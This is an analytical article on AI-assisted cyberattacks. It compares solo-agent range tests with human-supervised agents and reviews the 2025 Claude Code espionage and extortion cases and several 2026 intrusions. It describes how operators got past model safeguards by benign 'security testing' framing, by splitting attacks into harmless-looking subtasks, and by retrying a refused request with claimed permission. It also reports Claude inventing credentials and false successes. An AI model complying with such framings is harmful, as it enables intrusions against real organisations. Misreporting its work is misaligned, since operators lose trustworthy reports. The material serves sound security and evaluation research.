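# Human-directed AI hacking and the tests of AI agents working alone

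## Solo agents, assisted people and supervised agents

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write programs, read the output of other programs and decide what to try next. These abilities are very useful for hacking, so governments and AI companies test how well each new model can break into computer systems. They usually run a solo-agent evaluation, in which an AI agent (a model that can take actions on a computer as well as produce text) gets a goal and some tools and works without human help until it stops.

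Attackers have no reason to follow that rule. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation in which humans picked the targets and approved the main stages while Claude did most of the hands-on work. A lone agent's score may be a poor guide to what a person and an AI can do together, and it isn't obvious whether the score is too high or too low.

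### Chains, practice targets and harnesses

An attack chain is the sequence of stages in an intrusion, from finding a way in to taking data or causing damage. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. An intruder explores a company's public website and finds a page that ordinary visitors never see. A flaw in that page lets the intruder run commands on the web server. The intruder then gains administrator rights on the server, gets past its antivirus software, moves on to the machines behind it, such as the database server, and takes control of the whole group. Each stage depends on the one before, so an intruder who has the skill to exploit the flaw but never finds the page cannot reach the later stages.

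The simplest practice target, the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), leaves most of this out. The task is to recover a hidden string of text, the flag, from a deliberately weak program or website. The format comes from contests between human hackers; the first widely recognised one took place at the DEF CON conference in 1996. Scoring is easy because the flag is either right or wrong. But even expert-level CTFs "only test specific skills in isolation", according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

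Skill at single steps can go with failure at whole chains for a simple arithmetical reason. Take a chain of 32 steps and an agent that gets through each one 95 times in 100. If the steps are independent, the agent completes the chain with probability 0.95³², or about 19 times in 100. (Real steps are not independent, and some are far harder than others, so this is only an illustration.)

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack must pass through many linked steps. People also train on ranges. *Cyber Ranges*, a one-page guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes them as a safe and legal place to gain practical skills and test products. AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a corporate network and has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the whole chain would take humans 20 hours. According to AISI, the attacks in its ranges start after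 the attacker has gained access to the network, so they don't test how an attacker gets in.

A language model alone only produces text. A harness is the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to run commands. Programmers use harnesses such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code for ordinary work. A test therefore measures the combination of a model, a harness and a budget. The budget can matter a good deal. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, kept getting further into AISI's ranges as AISI let it process more text, up to the most the test allowed.

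Commercial models also come with safeguards meant to stop misuse: refusals, account bans and classifiers, which are separate programs that look for harmful requests or answers. One way attackers get past them is benign framing, which means presenting harmful work to the model as legitimate, for example as authorised security testing. By late 2025 AISI had found a way around the safeguards in every system it had tested, though the time it took to find a general bypass had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

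### Who does what

The same model can attack the same network under very different divisions of labour between human and model. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision and need not follow from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. They sort agents into five levels by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. For hacking, three arrangements are enough for now.

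A solo agent works from start to finish without human intervention. A tester picks the target and writes the goal beforehand, then decides afterwards whether the agent reached it.

An assisted person does the hacking and consults an AI, usually a chatbot. The person decides what to look at, describes the problem, reads the answer and types the commands. Even if the AI gives good advice, the attack fails if the person can't carry it out.

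A supervised agent runs the attack itself, while a human operator sets the goals. At certain decision points, the operator reviews the results so far and approves or redirects the next stage. Between decision points, the operator may do nothing.

| | Solo agent | Assisted person | Supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the target? | The tester, before the run | The person | The operator |
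| Who splits the work into tasks? | The agent | The person, perhaps on the AI's advice | The agent or its harness, within stages that the operator sets |
| Who runs the commands? | The agent | The person | The agent |
| Who checks the results? | The agent during the run, the tester afterwards | The person | The agent first, then the operator at decision points |

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Somebody may begin by asking a chatbot for advice, hand the next stage to an agent, and take over again when it gets stuck, which is roughly what Feng and colleagues call the collaborator level. They also use the word "operator" differently from security writers. Anthropic uses it for the humans who direct an intrusion, while Feng and colleagues use it for a user who leads the work personally and calls on the AI now and then, which is closer to an assisted person.

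Testing has concentrated on agents working without a human. Feng and colleagues complain that current benchmarks focus narrowly on whether an agent completes tasks by itself. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and tests, notes that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

### Four quantities

Fix a set of tasks, a time limit and a rule for what counts as success. Four quantities then describe the results:

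- S is the success rate of the solo agent.
- H is the success rate of people without AI.
- C is the success rate of comparable people with AI, either as assisted persons or as operators of a supervised agent.
- U is the uplift, C − H: the success of people with AI minus the success of comparable people without it.

S depends heavily on what counts as success. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so S is 30% if only a full takeover counts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across those attempts, so S is 69% if it measures the share of steps completed.

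H is also hard to measure. People working "without AI" normally still have ordinary internet access, as in the biological and chemical studies that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, discusses. Search engines now show users AI-written answers, and volunteers in the control group can use a chatbot at home. If either helps them, H rises and the measured uplift is smaller than the true uplift.

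"Uplift" has no settled meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several uses. The research institute RAND has used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, and AISI ties uplift studies to bad actors and real-world harm. OpenAI has used it for the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next, which would be a difference between two values of S and involve no people. The word also suggests an improvement, but C − H can be negative if people waste their time on bad advice.

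So S is not C, because a solo run has no person in it, and S is not U either, because nobody has subtracted what people could do already. S − H is tempting as a substitute for uplift. It tells whether the agent beats people, though, and people with an agent may gain more than that difference or much less. Two invented cases of 100 tasks each make the point:

| | H | S | C | U = C − H | C − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
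| The person adds to the agent | 10 | 40 | 60 | 50 | +20 |
| The person holds the agent back | 10 | 40 | 20 | 10 | −20 |

H and S are the same in both rows. In the row where the person adds to the agent, the solo score understates the team's score by 20 points. That team must be doing more than picking the better of two attempts. People alone solve 10 tasks and the agent alone solves 40, which makes at most 50 different tasks, but the team solves 60, so at least 10 of those are tasks that neither could solve separately. Perhaps the person noticed that the agent was following a false lead and sent it back to a clue it had dropped.

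In the case where the person holds the agent back, the solo score overstates the team's score by 20 points. At least 20 of the tasks that the agent would have solved alone go unsolved, maybe because the person stops promising runs too early. The uplift is still positive because the people double their own score, so researchers who measured only H and C would correctly conclude that AI helps them.

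A team with a supervised agent can do worse than the agent alone, because the operator doesn't know beforehand which interventions will do harm. An operator who never intervened would have the same success rate as the agent alone (C = S). An assisted person with a chatbot lacks this option, since nothing happens until the person types the commands. In a long chain, small changes in the success rate of each step compound. If human help raises the rate at each of 32 steps from 95% to 99%, the chance of completing the chain rises from about 19% to about 72%. If interventions lower the rate to 90%, the chance falls to about 3%.

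High uplift is also different from high danger. If AI help takes novices from 0 to 40 tasks and experts from 70 to 80, the novices gain more, but the experts are still the greater concern. C measures what an attacker can achieve, and U measures how much of that came from the AI.

There is a fair amount of evidence from outside hacking on how these quantities relate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. They distinguish human augmentation (C is higher than H) from human-AI synergy (C is higher than both H and S). On average, people with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers had found this pattern with mostly older kinds of AI in *When combinations of humans and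 AI are useful* (2024).

That is some reason to take the row where C is below S seriously, but not a strong one for hacking in particular. The results varied enormously between experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by humans. Teams also did better in studies where the human and the AI handled different parts of the task, which is roughly how a supervised agent works, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat this finding as exploratory.

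Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. Hacking research has a similar gap. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) measured H and C in a randomised trial with 157 people. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) later gave the same challenges to agents, but used newer models, so S and C were measured on different AIs.

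### Compared with what?

Whether a solo score is an understatement or an overstatement depends on what it is compared with, and two comparisons are easily confused. The first adds a human to the same task, which gives C − S. The second replaces the practice target with a real one, where the model's safeguards are on and there may be an active defender (a person or system that detects the attack and responds while it is under way).

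AISI's Zero Energy range, whose results came out in December 2026, tested AI agents working alone. It imitates a company that does sensitive research, with stronger protections than AISI's earlier ranges and no planted way through. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI's view that better harnesses, bigger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve them. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. Human help could not have raised the success rate on this range,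 because every completed run had already succeeded. It could only have saved time or money, or made a difference on a harder target.

The same test was easier for the agents in other ways. AISI had switched the safeguards off. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the intrusion, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. A real attacker would have to deal with safeguards and monitoring, get into the network, and avoid or outpace whoever was watching it. Help Net Security reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

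Defenders can also use AI, and Sperisen and colleagues note that tests with only an attacker don't account for this. How much this would lower an attacker's score depends on how good the defenders are.

An agent's solo score can therefore understate how well a team using the agent does on practice tasks and overstate how well the team does against real targets. For example, an agent might solve 40 of 100 practice tasks alone and a team using it might solve 60, while the same team succeeds against only 15 of 100 comparable real networks that are being monitored.

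Two questions about human-directed hacking remain open. The first is whether people working with an AI succeed more or less often than the AI alone on the same tasks, and how that depends on the person and on whether the AI is a chatbot or a supervised agent. The second is whether the AI's solo success rate in tests, which use a passive target and turn the safeguards off, is higher or lower than the success rate of an operator who faces safeguards and a network with active defenders.

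## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on accounts using Claude Code. Over the next ten days, its investigators mapped an espionage operation, banned the accounts as they identified them, and notified the affected organisations. The group behind the operation, which Anthropic labelled GTG-1002, had tried to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. If a handful means three to five, the success rate was about 10% to 17%.

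Most of the attention went to how the work was divided between Claude and its human operators. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work by itself. In a shorter summary, it put the human part at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". Claude was therefore a supervised agent. Unlike the agents in AISI's ranges, it attacked real networks and had its safeguards on.

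### From a target to stolen data

Much of the human work came before any attack began. The group built a framework that passed tasks to Claude Code, connected it to hacking tools and tracked progress. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, describes building the framework as the hardest part of the system. He says that once it existed, an operator would enter a target and click a button.

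Anthropic divides the operation into six phases. In the first, the operators chose the targets and the framework set Claude to work on several of them in parallel. Because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, the operators also claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be using Claude for defensive testing.

Claude then did nearly all of the reconnaissance. It catalogued the targets' systems, kept a separate record for each target and looked for weaknesses. In one of the successful intrusions, it mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the valuable systems, such as databases. According to Klein, Claude sent its findings to a human and waited for the human to review them before starting the next step.

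In the third phase, Claude looked for a way in. It identified a flaw, wrote code to exploit it, confirmed that the flaw was exploitable and wrote up the result. An operator read the write-up and approved the attack, and Claude carried it out.

Once inside, Claude collected credentials (usernames, passwords and their equivalents), tried them on other machines and worked out what each one gave access to. In this fourth phase, the operators reviewed the credentials and decided whether Claude could enter particularly sensitive systems.

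Claude had the most freedom in the fifth phase, data collection. It searched one technology company's databases, extracted records and sorted them by their value as intelligence. The operators came in at the end to approve what to take.

Anthropic counts documentation as the sixth phase, although it went on throughout the campaign. Claude kept files on the systems it had found, the credentials it had collected and the progress of each attack. An operator could use these files to take over from a colleague or resume after an interruption. Anthropic also sees signs that the group later handed its access to other teams for longer-term use.

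So the operators chose the target and what to steal, and they approved the attack and the use of stolen credentials. It isn't clear that they had to make these decisions themselves. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified about the case in December 2025. In the hearing record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), he lists the need for human approval among the campaign's "critical limitations". But the approvals may have been a design decision, in Feng and colleagues' sense, rather than a limit on what Claude could do. Anthropic does not report how Claude would have performed without stopping for approval.

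It is also unclear whether the four to six decision points are the total for the whole operation or the number for each target. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, takes them as the total, writing in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that the operators intervened only four to six times in "the entire campaign". But Anthropic also uses "campaign" for the attack on a single target. If the figure is per target, 30 targets would give 120 to 180 decisions, or probably fewer, because most of the attacks failed and some presumably ended early.

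### Hours of AI work, minutes of human work

Anthropic gives two examples of how long Claude and the operators each spent on the same task. The ratios are calculated from its figures.

| Example | Claude | Operators | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 60 ÷ 10 = 6 | 240 ÷ 2 = 120 |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 120 ÷ 20 = 6 | 360 ÷ 5 = 72 |

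The extreme ratios come from pairing the shortest run with the longest review, or the longest run with the shortest review. If longer runs got longer reviews, each run lasted 24 to 30 times as long as its review in the first example and 18 to 24 times as long in the second. An operator who only reviewed could then keep roughly two dozen runs going at once, which helps explain how the group worked on many targets in parallel.

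An hour of an AI's running time might replace five minutes of a person's work or a week of it, so Claude didn't necessarily do two dozen times as much work as the operator. Klein and Graham compare labour more directly, and both estimate that Claude did the work of a team of about ten people. Their estimates measure labour saved rather than success rates, so they aren't uplift in the sense of C − H.

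The times don't fit the 80–90% figure very well either. If Claude accounted for 80–90% of the time spent, the ratio of its time to the operators' time would be between 4 and 9, and only the low ends of the two examples fall in that range. The operators may have done more work outside the examples, or the percentage may not be a share of time. Anthropic has variously called it a share of tactical operations, of the campaign, of the campaign's tasks, and of work that people previously had to do. These measures can differ widely. If Claude runs nine scans that take a minute each, and an operator then spends an hour on one decision, Claude has done 90% of the tasks in 13% of the time. None of Anthropic's descriptions clearly includes building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part.

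### Who split the work, and what the splitting did

The framework also used Claude to break an attack into technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing credentials, and to hand them to other instances of Claude, called sub-agents. The operators therefore didn't have to write out each small task themselves. Anthropic writes in its summary that the attackers broke down the attacks. Both descriptions can be right, since people designed the framework and Claude split up the attacks within it.

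Splitting the attack into small tasks made the work easier. A sub-agent that only has to test a list of credentials doesn't need to track the whole operation, and if it fails, another can repeat that task without restarting the attack.

Splitting the attack into small tasks also hid its purpose. Security professionals scan networks and test logins every day, so little in a single request of this kind would make a sub-agent refuse it or a classifier flag it. Later research, such as *FragBench* (2026), has studied attacks split into harmless-looking pieces across several sessions.

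The disguise can't have been complete, though, if Claude was doing the splitting, because the instance dividing the break-in into tasks would have had more information about it than the sub-agents did. The benign framing presumably mattered more at that point, since professional testers do attack whole networks with the owner's permission, and many of the steps look the same. Neither the splitting nor the framing could hide the amount of activity. Anthropic reports that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection, which Graham places within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Lee concludes that oversight has to connect related activity and can't judge each action in isolation.

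When testers of solo agents switch the safeguards off, hiding a task's purpose doesn't help the agent, but splitting the work into smaller tasks can still make it easier. A tester who uses a simple harness may therefore record a lower score than an attacker would get from the same model after putting serious effort into a better harness.

### Why the operators had to check

According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings to the operators and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Graham adds that it sometimes claimed to have succeeded when it had not. Anthropic concludes that the attackers had to validate every claimed result carefully, and that this remains an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

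In an attack chain, a false result does its damage at the next stage. An invented password is easy to catch because it fails as soon as somebody tries it, although a run of failed logins can also alert the victim. Recognizing that a supposedly secret document is already public is harder, because the reviewer has to know something about the subject. A false report of success could do the most damage, since an operator who believes it may stop working on a target that has not been breached. An agent in a capture-the-flag challenge avoids much of this trouble because the scoring system rejects wrong flags.

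The operators would have had difficulty carefully validating everything in reviews of 2 to 10 minutes. They may have checked only what they needed for the next decision, or done the rest of the checking at other times.

Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, suggests in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that the errors might explain why the hackers got into so few of their targets. The targets' defences might also explain it, and Anthropic does not say why the other attacks failed. But if unreliable results were a large part of the problem, the operators probably achieved more than Claude would have alone, by catching mistakes that it would have acted on.

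### The extortion case of August 2025

Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) had described a criminal, labelled GTG-2002, who also used Claude Code. The criminal stole data and threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude scanned for vulnerable systems, helped during the intrusions and sorted the stolen data. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, and were occasionally higher. As in the espionage campaign, the criminal made the work look benign by claiming it was authorised security testing.

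Anthropic called this "vibe hacking". In November, it wrote that humans had been "very much in the loop" in the extortion case, while the operators of GTG-1002 stepped in much less often, even though their operation was larger.

Anthropic had described the case somewhat differently in August, when it wrote that Claude made both tactical and strategic decisions, including which data to take and how to word the demands. Klein told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*.

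The two accounts may be compatible, because how often a person steps in doesn't determine who makes the important choices. The extortionist seems to have worked alongside Claude during live intrusions and directed it closely, but gave it considerable influence over what to steal and how much to demand. The operators of GTG-1002 made the big choices themselves and let Claude work alone for hours in between. It would be hard to place both cases on a single scale from assisted to autonomous.

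The extortionist had 17 victims and GTG-1002 had a handful, but that difference doesn't show that closer human direction works better either. The extortionist used Claude to scan thousands of remote-access systems for weak ones and went after organisations that turned out to be exposed, whereas GTG-1002 picked its targets beforehand. Nobody has published how many organisations the extortionist tried and failed to enter, so the two success rates can't be compared.

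### The dispute over GTG-1002

Many security researchers thought that Anthropic had published too little evidence. Reports of intrusions normally include indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers or the fingerprints of their files, so that other organisations can search their own systems for them. Anthropic's November report had none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that it contained nothing defenders could act on. Murray points out that organisations could not tell from it whether the same group had attacked them. A security specialist who writes as djnn complained that little of the information was verifiable, according to The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*. The same article notes that Anthropic named none of the hacking tools. It contrasts Anthropic's report with one that the security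 firm Volexity had published a month before, which covered another suspected Chinese group that used language models and did include indicators. BleepingComputer, a security news site, asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to a copy of its article in the AI Incident Database.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with. Graham repeated this to the House Committee on Homeland Security and said the recipients included other leading AI companies. Private sharing addresses part of Beaumont's complaint by letting those partners protect themselves, but it doesn't help outsiders check whether Anthropic's account is right.

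The 80–90% figure was the other main target of criticism. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, doubts it in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. She sees "a hybrid model" in which humans supervised the critical decisions, and thinks existing frameworks and scripts could have brought similar efficiency gains. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University finds many of the details plausible but probably overstated. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, welcomed the disclosure but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI".

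Anthropic says it based the figure on an analysis of tempo, request volumes and patterns of activity. At its peak, the operation involved several requests per second, which is good evidence that nobody was typing each instruction by hand. It is much weaker evidence on Easterly's question, because an ordinary script might have done many of the steps just as well. Anthropic's summary first gave the speed as "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Lee still used the uncorrected figure when he wrote about the December hearing. The committee members who called that hearing described the operation more cautiously than Anthropic did, as "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025).

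Two of the critics' objections rest on facts that Anthropic accepts. Most of the attacks failed, as Graham told Congress. Anthropic had also written that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, and Graham said that the campaign produced no fundamentally new methods of attack. The two sides disagree about what the use of common tools means. Beaumont argued that defenders can already detect such techniques. Anthropic argues that common tools make the case more worrying, because anyone can get them and the AI supplies the labour. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, takes a similar view in Live Science, calling the attacks "trivial" but saying it was new for an AI to do so much of the coordinating. That seems right, but it doesn't show that a beginner could have done the same in 2025, since skilled people had to build the framework.

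Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. LeCun had an interest in the matter, because Meta had released openly available models. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the report "marketing guff". Anthropic also has an interest, because it recommends AI, including its own, as a defence against such attacks. But a company that only wanted to advertise Claude would hardly have highlighted that Claude invented credentials.

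In its summary, Anthropic attributed the operation with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Klein cited overlaps with earlier Chinese groups, the choice of targets, and the attackers' working hours, which were nine to six with weekends off and an apparent break on a Chinese holiday. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that such a group would use a closely watched American model, and suspected that the hackers wanted to be noticed. The division of labour between the operators and Claude is the same whoever they were. Their identity matters more for judging who else could copy them, since a state-backed group has the resources to build a framework that a lone criminal might not.

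### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic has better evidence of how Claude was used than anyone else outside the group, because it could examine the operators' requests and Claude's output, which the victims could not. Its account therefore deserves a fair amount of trust when it says, for example, that the operators claimed to be doing defensive testing, that tasks were split among sub-agents, and that Claude produced false results.

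Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how Claude was used. The operators could have planned attacks in a meeting, checked stolen files on their own computers or typed commands by hand without leaving a trace in Anthropic's records. Unless they also used another company's AI, humans would have done most of this unrecorded work. If the AI's share of the work is calculated from those records, the percentage is therefore more likely to be too high than too low.

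Several later accounts describe the campaign, but they add limited confirmation. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacking techniques, has an entry on the campaign that cites the same reference for every technique. Graham testified under oath, which makes a deliberate falsehood riskier, but he was reporting his own company's investigation.

Even if every detail is accurate, the case provides only one of the quantities needed to judge the scores of agents tested alone. That quantity is C, the success rate of operators with a supervised agent against real targets, which was roughly a handful in 30. Nobody knows how many of the same organisations Claude would have breached alone, or how many the group would have breached without it. A well-resourced espionage group might have got into a few of them anyway. If Anthropic's account is right, the case does establish that operators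 could get an agent to do most of the hands-on work of a real intrusion despite its safeguards, and that this sometimes succeeded.

Anthropic disclosed more the following year. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators of compromise, although Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that it gives no broader figures on how much misuse the company detects. According to Anthropic, GTG-1002's way of working had by then spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, and publicly available frameworks reproduced much of what the group had built.

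## Intrusions of 2026 by novices, criminals and state operators

The group behind GTG-1002 was skilled enough to build its own framework and, if Anthropic is right, had state backing. The attackers of 2026 were more varied. They included a low-skilled intruder who broke into at least 14 companies, a lone political activist, extortionists and spies. All of them gave AI agents a large share of the hacking, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the operator's own skill matters.

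The cases can be compared by who does four jobs: choosing the targets, splitting the work into tasks, checking whether the results are real, and fixing whatever goes wrong. In a test of an agent working alone, the tester chooses the target and the agent must do the rest. In an intrusion, the human operator can do any of the four jobs or leave them all to the agent.

### How the cases came to light

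Anthropic took the cases in its September 2026 report from operations it had disrupted since December 2025. It picked the most notable and novel ones, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Operators whose agents failed were probably left out. The cases can therefore show what attackers have managed to do with AI, but not how often they succeed. Some of these attackers also used other companies' models, and Anthropic can't observe that use.

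Firms that investigate break-ins for victims can see the damage, but they usually have to infer whether a person or an AI ran the commands. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, from Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a ransomware case in which the attacker claimed during negotiations to have used AI agents. An extortionist may well exaggerate to frighten the victim into paying. Unit 42 also found files of the kind that agents use to pass information to each other, which are better evidence than the attacker's claim.

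Investigators sometimes get the attacker's own logs, because coding agents such as Claude Code record each session on the computer where they run, and attackers occasionally leave these records exposed. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on a large collection of these logs. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the logs come from hackers of all skill levels, who mostly used closed models. A full log includes the vague instructions, failed attempts and refusals that a company's summary tends to leave out. But researchers only get logs from attackers who fail to protect them, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented.

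### An unskilled intruder and at least 14 companies

The most detailed record of a single attacker comes from OALABS, a security research group. A friend of the group found that someone had broken into a server and was using it to attack other organisations. The intruder had installed Claude Code on the server, as well as OpenAI's Codex, which they used occasionally, so the friend could download the complete logs. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, published in June 2026, analyses more than 1,000 sessions. There was so much material that OALABS had Claude write a program to sort it.

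The intruder's instructions were often vague. Claude worked out which of a target's systems were exposed, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, confirmed that it had access and collected the data. After each success, it wrote a report in the style of a professional security test, including an estimate of the stolen data's value. OALABS concluded that the intruder didn't need to be an expert and only had to make the requests sound benign, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*.

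Claude blocked nine requests and Codex blocked one, so a block occurred in no more than about 1% of sessions. Most blocks came when the intruder asked how to make money from the stolen data, though the intruder eventually got a list of suggestions.

The logs contain no confirmation that the intruder earned any money. Perhaps the AI could enable an unskilled person to break in but not to negotiate with victims or find buyers. Or the intruder may have sold the data elsewhere, where Claude would have had no record of the sale.

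OALABS could read what the intruder typed and what Claude did with it, and it found that most of the technical knowledge came from Claude. That is much better evidence about skill than anyone has for the other cases. OALABS also cites the intruder's vague instructions and remarkable carelessness, such as giving Claude enough information to identify its user, as signs of low skill, but neither is conclusive. An expert might give short instructions to a capable agent. Anthropic describes experienced criminals who did, and one of them exposed parts of their own infrastructure too. The intruder had stolen other people's Claude installations before, so they weren't a complete beginner.

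### Criminals and a lone activist

Gambit Security investigated a suspected ransomware operator who used Claude Code inside six organisations in late June 2026. Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports that the operator already had access to the systems and stayed closely involved. At one victim, the operator asked Claude which databases mattered most. Claude ranked them and then, at the operator's request, prepared copies of the data and moved one of the copies out of the network.

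In another intrusion, Claude refused to continue because it recognised a live system and had no confirmation that the owner had agreed to a test. The operator tried again in a new session, claiming to have permission, and Claude complied.

At an Australian energy utility, Claude tried to change the settings of a firewall, a device that controls which traffic can enter or leave a network. Its first attempts failed, so it edited the firewall's whole configuration and uploaded the new version. The firewall then became unreachable. A mistake like this might end the run in a cyber range, but at a real company it is also likely to make engineers investigate. Gambit found that AI-assisted work had left other clues in victims' systems, including labels that could reveal the attack.

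The operators whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50014 left more to their agents. Anthropic suspects that they are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and demands money not to publish it. The operators typically set a general goal, and the AI examined the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and kept going until it had finished. The operator may often not have understood the victim's systems at all. One affiliate broke into a software provider and collected login tokens for more than 40 corporate customers in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In another breach, the attackers went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

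In a faster and broader case from the second quarter of 2026, an attacker entered one organisation's cloud systems and used them to steal thousands of credentials from third parties in under six hours, according to Google's breach investigation team, Mandiant. The attacker used an AI coding chatbot and a set of agent instructions to plan, build and run the theft. Google published the case that September in Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, which covers misuse of Gemini and of other companies' AI tools. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the analysts as saying that the AI managed the scanning and fixed problems in real time without manual intervention.

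The attacker had written playbooks for the scanning and harvesting beforehand, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). As with GTG-1002's framework, some of the human direction came before the attack began. An agent in a solo-agent evaluation normally has no such playbook for its target.

The attacker described by Unit 42 took less than ten hours to get from the first breach to control of the victim's most important credentials and cloud AI systems. Unit 42 judges that several professional teams would normally need around two weeks to have the same impact, though no human team attacked the same network. If two weeks means 80 working hours, the attack was at least eight times as fast, and it saved even more labour because one attacker replaced several teams. The attacker set the objectives and made the consequential decisions, while the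 agents carried out the attack and adapted to what they found. An attempt to plant backdoors in the company's code failed because the company restricted who could change it.

The activist, GTG-50029, used Claude against European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist's framework managed sub-agents that explored the targets, reviewed code and vetted findings from different AI models. This one person got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic tracked as targets.

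### Spies who supervised some stages closely and others hardly at all

Anthropic links GTG-20006 to Russian espionage. It counts more than 20 organisations in the group's plans, reconnaissance and live operations, most of them connected to governments or defence in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. CyberScoop reports in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations. That is a stronger claim, because Anthropic's count includes organisations that the group may only have scouted or planned to attack. The group did take email from at least eight organisations, and more than 300,000 identity records from a government agency in North Africa.

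The division of labour between humans and AI varied widely within the same campaign. In the phishing operations, where the group tricked people into giving up access to their accounts, AI workflows set up the infrastructure, sent the messages and watched for victims. A human intervened mainly to refine the workflows' instructions. Other agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and modified it if so. Humans were more involved inside victims' networks, where Claude ran commands under the operator's direction. Anthropic writes that a human made each targeting decision. Some scheduled jobs, though, renewed stolen access and collected data without human involvement.

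The statement that the operator "mainly adjusted the workflows" fits the phishing but not the intrusions, so it would be misleading to call the whole operation autonomous on that basis.

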